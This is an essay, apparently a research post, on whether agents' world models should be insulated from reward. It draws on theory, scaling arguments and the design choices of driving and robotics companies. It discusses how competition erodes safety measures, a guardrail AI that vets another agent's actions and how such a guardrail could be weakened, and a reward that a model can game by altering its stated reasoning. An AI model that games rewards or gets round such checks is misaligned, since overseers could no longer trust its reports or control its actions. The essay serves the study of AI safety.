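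The reason is that the product gives no information about one picture until the network can read the others, since multiplying by an unknown sign makes the result equally likely to be positive or negative. In a second test, the network had to pick from k stocks, one of which was certain to rise while the rest moved at random. Training on profit and training on the identity of the right stock gave the same gradient on average, but at the start of training the gradient from profit was about k times as noisy. A reward at the end of a long task is noisy for a similar reason, since it depends on many events besides the choice the agent is trying to evaluate.

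These results support adding prediction losses, but not blocking reward. The successful network in the picture test trained on the final product as well as the individual numbers, much as EfficientZero trains on both reward and prediction. *Limits of End-to-End Learning* (2017) goes further and suggests that training a vision module independently is far more efficient than training it through a policy's sparse, delayed rewards. It also warns that modules trained together can slow each other's learning or even cause it to break down completely.

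Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, calculate how much training data a learner can save by seeing intermediate steps. The learner must infer a rule that generates T tokens in sequence, the last of which is the answer. If the training examples show every token, the number of examples needed does not depend on T. If they show only the answer, the number can grow in proportion to T, or at almost any slower rate, depending on the family of possible rules. A chain of 1,000 steps can therefore need on the order of 1,000 times as many examples as a single step. An agent that observes the result of each action resembles the learner that sees every token, while one that learns only from a final reward resembles the learner that sees only the answer. The theorem assumes that the family of rules contains the true one, so it does not cover misspecified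 models.

Learning the whole can also be easier than learning the parts. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a family of rules that differ in the first token they produce but always produce the same second token. A learner may need arbitrarily many examples to predict the first token but needs none to predict the second. A world model has the same problem when a scene contains complicated details that don't affect the outcome, such as the coloured squares behind the simulated robots.

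### How the gap changes with scale

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Sutton called the bitter lesson an empirical observation about a particular period in history, so experiments are needed to determine whether it applies to insulating a world model from reward. To show that it does, they would have to find that the advantage of coupling the model to reward grows with scale, because a constant advantage would matter much less.

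Suppose a coupled agent's error rate falls with computation C as C^(−0.1), and an insulated agent's error rate is always 5% higher. The insulated agent then needs 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.6, times as much computation to match the coupled one at any scale. Now suppose the insulated agent's error rate instead falls more slowly, as C^(−0.095). To match the coupled agent, it needs about twice as much computation when the coupled agent uses a million units, and about four times as much at a trillion units. Sutton's cases resemble this second pattern, since progress with hand-built knowledge levelled off.

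The theory of misspecified models suggests that the gap could instead shrink, because a larger network has less need for a signal about what to leave out. The cart-pole test by Freeman and colleagues fits this prediction. But developers also use larger networks for harder tasks in more complicated worlds. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton and Javed argued that the world will always be vastly more complex than any agent, so agents will always have to make severe approximations. If they are right, every world model is misspecified, and coupling could keep an advantage at any scale, though that advantage might not grow.

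No published study appears to have compared coupled and insulated world models at several sizes. Such a study would need to tune both versions separately at each size, then calculate how much extra computation the insulated version needs to match the coupled one.

The closest evidence comes from image recognition. *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation* (2026) compares end-to-end training with training each layer separately on self-supervised losses. End-to-end training was more accurate in narrow networks, but the gap shrank as the networks widened. It almost vanished at 16 times the original width, and layer-by-layer training was ahead at 32 times. This was partly because the widest end-to-end network got worse late in training. At its best, it was only slightly behind the layer-by-layer network.

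This shows that a gap caused by blocked gradients can shrink as networks grow. But neither method used reward, and the barriers separated layers of an image network, not a world model from a policy. The result may not hold for other ways of dividing a network. *DeInfoReg* (2025) reports that most methods that block gradients between modules have performed worse than ordinary training, although a few have matched it. It also reports that researchers have tested most of these methods only on relatively simple networks.

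Evidence from language models comes from a much larger scale, but it does not isolate the effect of the reward gradient. OpenAI's reliance on later training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 might suggest that coupling the world model to reward becomes more valuable as models improve. To test this, a developer would have to give an insulated predictor the same total computation as a coupled model, including what is used to search for and check answers.

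## What developers do under competition

Companies that build robots and self-driving cars choose between coupled and insulated designs, and many have explained their choices. This evidence is observational. A company that trains end to end presumably expects to gain from it, but its results also depend on its sensors, data and budget, and its public statements are partly for investors. As in the robot and driving experiments, the choices mostly concern the action-imitation gradient, not reward.

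### Driving companies moved towards joint training

Early self-driving systems divided driving among modules. Perception listed the objects around the car, prediction estimated where they would go, and planning chose a path. Engineers decided what information passed from one module to the next.

UniAD, a research system that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and its partners published in 2023, keeps separate modules for tracking objects, drawing a map, forecasting motion and planning a path, but the modules exchange learned features. The planning loss trains earlier modules as well as the planner. The coupling was incomplete, however, because the researchers first trained tracking and mapping alone, then trained all the modules together with the image encoder frozen to save memory.

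Tesla describes a more complete form of coupling. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes an October 2025 post by Ashok Elluswamy, the head of Tesla's AI software, saying that gradients "flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs". His main reason for this design is that human judgement is hard to write down as rules. For example, a driver may avoid a puddle by briefly entering an empty oncoming lane, and Tesla's network learns from human driving when this is worthwhile. In a talk that month, *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* (2025), he also said that the boundary between perception and planning is ill-defined and can lose information. Tesla still reconstructs scenes in 3D, which helps engineers interpret and test the network. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*,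 Elluswamy said that Tesla used to prefer separate modules because they were much easier to debug. Tesla gave up that advantage for the performance it expected from coupling.

The British company Wayve also uses one large network that takes in sensor data and outputs motion. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, confirmed this in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. Training such a network end to end lets driving errors change how it interprets the scene. Wayve argues that this approach adapts more easily to new cities. The company's diagram of the system includes a "safety expert sub-system", but Understanding AI found no details of how it works.

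Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that supports end-to-end training, despite the company's reputation for modular design. Training signals from planning can therefore reach perception. The model also outputs objects, their attributes and a map of the road, so engineers can still read and test much of what perception produces. These outputs help software in the car check that a planned path is safe, make large simulations efficient and realistic, and provide feedback for evaluation and reinforcement learning. The slides in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) show the same structure. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that a single undivided network is easy to start with but "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale.

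Mobileye has kept perception and planning more separate. Its *Compound AI*, from July 2025, describes perception, planning and actuation as layers that it develops and refines independently, which suggests that perception isn't retrained on planning errors. A vision-language model gives the planner structured advice about a scene, but Mobileye doesn't let it output a path, because the company wants to keep generative models out of safety-critical control. Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, co-wrote the 2016 argument that training in parts can need far less data. In Techtime's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*, he says that planning needs much more data than perception, so Mobileye trains the planner extensively in simulation.

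Three of these four companies use joint training, which is some evidence that coupling improves driving. But Elluswamy's complaint about lost information applies mainly to hand-designed lists of objects. An insulated network could instead pass all its learned features to the planner, and none of the companies reports comparing that design with a coupled one. Their driving records can't show whether coupling helps, because the companies differ in many other ways. For example, Waymo's cars carry lidar and radar, while Tesla relies on cameras.

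Waymo and Tesla also build predictive models that run outside the car. Waymo (2026) introduced a world model that generates realistic camera and lidar data for simulated drives, and Tesla has a neural simulator. Neither company describes training its simulator to raise the driving software's score, and both have a commercial reason not to. If risky driving usually turned out well in the simulator, dangerous software could pass its tests, and the company would have to pay for the resulting crashes.

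### Robot developers started blocking gradients

Many robot developers have moved toward insulation. Physical Intelligence let the gradient from π0's action expert reach the model's backbone, and *Scaling by Diversified Experience for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes that π0 can't answer questions about images. Hancock and colleagues list its successor, π0.5, among the models that block this gradient, along with *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a driving model from NVIDIA, and *MolmoAct2* (2026), a robot model. Ren, Liu and colleagues use the same method for laboratory robots in *LabVLA* (2026), and Magiclab Robotics uses it in *Magic-W0* (2026). X Square Robot, by contrast, defends coupling the action expert to the backbone in its *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (2026).

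| Model | Action expert's gradient into the backbone | Developers' stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Blocked | Protects pretrained knowledge from a new, untrained expert |
| Alpamayo-R1 | Blocked | Part of a design that simplifies training, speeds up decoding and improves simulated driving |
| LabVLA | Blocked | Reduces interference with features tied to language |
| MolmoAct2 | Blocked in general training, allowed in fine-tuning | Blocking brought no consistent gain in fine-tuning |
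| Magic-W0 | Blocked in pretraining, allowed in fine-tuning | Reduces interference between training objectives |
| Wall-OSS-0.5 | Allowed | Lets precise action targets shape the backbone |

None of these reasons concerns biased beliefs. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, gives similar reasons. Developers who insulate to improve performance can stop insulating when their results change, as the MolmoAct2 team did between two stages of the same project.

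Developers also add insulation because of test results. In *FineART*, Choghari, Kooijmans and colleagues (2026) added it to a public version of π0.5. The model's average score over six two-armed tasks rose from 67.6 to 72.6 when it also learned to predict its next subtask, and from 59.1 to 67.1 when it didn't. X Square Robot decided against insulating Wall-OSS-0.5 after running its own tests. After the early part of training, the action expert supplied only about 5% of the update to the backbone, but the company kept the expert's gradient because it judged that even a small contribution improved the robot's actions. For an earlier version, described in *Igniting VLMs toward the Embodied Space* (2025), the company froze the backbone while the new expert learned and then trained both together.

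Some of these models are also less insulated than the table suggests. In Magic-W0, the stop-gradient protects the vision-language backbone but not the separate networks that predict how the scene will move and what it will contain. These networks are the part of Magic-W0 that most resembles a world model. The action expert uses them, and its loss can change them throughout training, including pretraining.

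NVIDIA blocks the action expert's gradient from reaching Alpamayo-R1's backbone, but later uses reinforcement learning to train the backbone through its written reasoning and action tokens. The reward depends on how well the reasoning matches a reference explanation, whether the planned path matches the reasoning, and whether the path is safe, smooth and close to a human driver's. The comparison with a reference encourages the model to describe the scene correctly. But the model can earn the consistency reward by changing either its path or its explanation, so that part of the reward does not favour accuracy.

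### Costs and benefits for a developer

Developers compete on task performance, both for customers and on benchmarks, so they have an incentive to train end to end wherever that raises scores. The strongest commercial reason to insulate the world model from reward is probably that one world model can serve many tasks.

Suppose a shared, insulated world model costs 100 units to train, plus 5 for each task's policy, while a separate end-to-end model costs 60 per task. End-to-end training is cheaper for one task (60 versus 105), but sharing is cheaper for two (110 versus 120) or more. For ten tasks, sharing costs 150 and end-to-end training costs 600, a difference of 45 per task. End-to-end training is then worth the extra cost only if it adds more than 45 units of value per task.

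A third option weakens this argument. The developer could train the shared model once, then let each task's gradient change a separate copy. If this costs 10 per task instead of 5, coupling needs to add only 5 units of value per task to break even. *MolmoAct2* also used most of its compute early. Its two general stages took about 8,100 GPU-hours, and adapting it to each of its three main robots took 1,200 to 2,300 more. Sharing therefore gives developers a reason to insulate the compute-heavy early stages, but much less reason to insulate the last one.

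Insulation also makes faults easier to find. If a car brakes for no visible reason, engineers want to know whether perception reported an obstacle that wasn't there or the planner misjudged a real one. In a coupled system, correcting the planner may also change perception, so they have to test both again. But a coupled system with readable outputs, such as Waymo's, keeps part of this advantage. Insulation can also help a model retain general skills, but X Square Robot reports that Wall-OSS-0.5 kept its broad vision-language ability under coupled training that also included image-and-text data.

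### Selection can bring reward back

Developers can let reward shape an insulated world model by choosing which version to keep. The MolmoAct2 team, for example, trained one model for 50,000 updates but used the whole model, including the backbone, from update 40,000 because that version performed best.

How selection affects a world model's beliefs depends on the score used. In the forecasting example from the opening section, an event has a true probability of 0.30, and betting on it is profitable only if the probability is above 1/3. Suppose a developer trains ten world models on prediction alone, and their forecasts vary around 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the developer keeps the model with the highest imagined return, its forecast will typically be about 0.38, and the agent will take a losing bet. This happens even though no reward gradient was involved and each model's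 forecast was as likely to be too low as too high.

Selecting such models by real return rejects those with forecasts above 1/3, which will be about a quarter of them. But like a gradient from real return, it doesn't favour the most accurate of the rest.

Selection is much weaker than a gradient. Choosing one of ten models provides at most 3.3 bits of information, and choosing one of 1,000 provides about 10, whereas a gradient can adjust billions of weights at every step. However, developers may select again whenever they compare network sizes, loss weights or datasets, and the effects can add up.

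Developers also select data by success. The MolmoAct2 team used an automatic reward score to decide which community datasets to keep, and Ren and colleagues discard simulated demonstrations that fail. This suits a policy that learns by imitation, but a world model trained on the same recordings would predict success too often, as in the lava example. A rule that only required stop-gradients would cover neither kind of selection.

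### When a developer would give up insulation

AI safety researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the performance or money that a developer gives up for a safer design. Competition makes this sacrifice harder because a rival can gain an advantage by not making it.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this problem as a race. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which lowers its capability by s. The team with the highest remaining capability wins, and its AI avoids disaster with probability s. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the enmity between teams.

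Suppose that there are two teams, and both know that one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses s, the follower can win by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff is then about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win. The follower cuts safety if

s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which means s > Δ/e

If the leader is ahead by Δ and the enmity between teams is e, the leader can choose a safety level of at most Δ/e without giving the follower a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.3, the limit is 0.3 if e is 1, and 0.6 if e is 0.5. Armstrong and his co-authors found that more teams, more enmity, and more knowledge of one another's capabilities can all increase the danger.

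The same reasoning applies to insulation. Suppose the leader insulates its world model, which lowers performance by k but makes its AI safe. A follower can overtake by coupling its own world model to reward only if k exceeds the lead. It benefits only if its coupled AI's chance of being safe, q, exceeds 1 − e, where e measures the rivalry between developers. A developer who doubts that insulation matters for safety will estimate q to be close to 1, so even slight rivalry is enough to make coupling seem worthwhile. Current robot developers do not treat insulation as protection against disaster, so this model suggests that they would abandon it readily.

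The performance gap matters only relative to a developer's lead over its competitors. The best insulated driving model in the tests by Hancock and colleagues made about 8% less progress than the best coupled one. A gap of that size could decide a contest between companies with nearly equal products, but a company far ahead could accept it and stay ahead.

Developers must also be able to detect the performance gap before they can respond to it. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 52% success, a company needs about 9,800 trials of each version. Choghari and colleagues ran 3,400 trials in total. A robot company might therefore never notice a two-point drop in success rate, while a driving company with a large simulator could measure it easily. Customers can compare how well products perform, but they usually can't tell whether a world model is biased. They may therefore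 favor products whose world models are coupled to reward, without knowing what risk the coupling adds.

Developers may drop insulation even when the performance gap is too small to detect. The MolmoAct2 team dropped the stop-gradient in fine-tuning after finding no consistent benefit from keeping it, and did not need evidence that coupling was better.

### Proposals that depend on separation

Scientist AI, the insulated predictor proposed by Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues, would have to survive this kind of competition. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests uses in which the predictor would not need to compete directly with agents. The predictor could help scientists develop and test theories, or act as a guardrail that estimates whether another AI's planned action would cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. The paper also argues that more computation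 would bring the predictor's answers closer to correct, so its safety and accuracy would improve together.

A company that used Scientist AI as a guardrail could keep its coupled agent and avoid any performance loss from insulating the agent's world model. But it would have to pay for a second model, wait for that model's checks and accept that some useful actions would be blocked. The second model could be expensive. Bengio told *The Guardian* in June 2025 that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. He said he hoped to persuade donors, governments or AI companies to fund training on the same scale as the leading models.

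Developers could reduce this cost by building both systems from one pretrained network, with separate add-on weights for each, as WM-PPO does for language agents. But the guardrail and the agent would then share any mistakes from pretraining, so the guardrail might approve a plan because of the same mistake that led the agent to propose it. Competition could also lead a company to weaken a guardrail without changing its training, by raising the level of risk at which the guardrail blocks an action.

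### Would competition remove insulation?

Language models are the strongest evidence that competition would lead developers to train world models on reward. Leading developers already use reward to train all of a language model's weights, because this makes the model much more useful. Tesla's history also suggests that easier debugging may not be enough reason for a company to keep the parts of a system separate. Once a company has a good pretrained model, it can train that model on reward for a particular task at little extra cost, and rivals that see the resulting scores have a reason to do the same.

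Competition may not always favour end-to-end training. Blocking a gradient sometimes improves performance, which gives developers a competitive reason to do it. Better predictive training may also close the remaining performance gap, as the video-trained robot models suggest. Companies that sell access to forecasts, or use a world model to test their own products, lose money if that model is too optimistic, so they have a reason to insulate it from reward. Regulators and courts can add to this pressure by making companies pay for accidents or prove that their systems are safe. But they can also accept evidence about a product's behaviour, which a system without an insulated world model can provide.

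Pressure to couple the world model to reward is therefore probably strongest in the last stage of training, where coupling costs little and the gain is easy to measure. A developer could save an insulated copy of the world model before that stage and use it to check the agent's forecasts. Storing the copy would cost very little, but it would need further training on prediction to keep up with new situations. Outsiders would find it hard to verify that the copy was insulated, because a stop-gradient doesn't change what a network computes when it runs. An inspector would need the training code and records, including those showing which versions the developer discarded.
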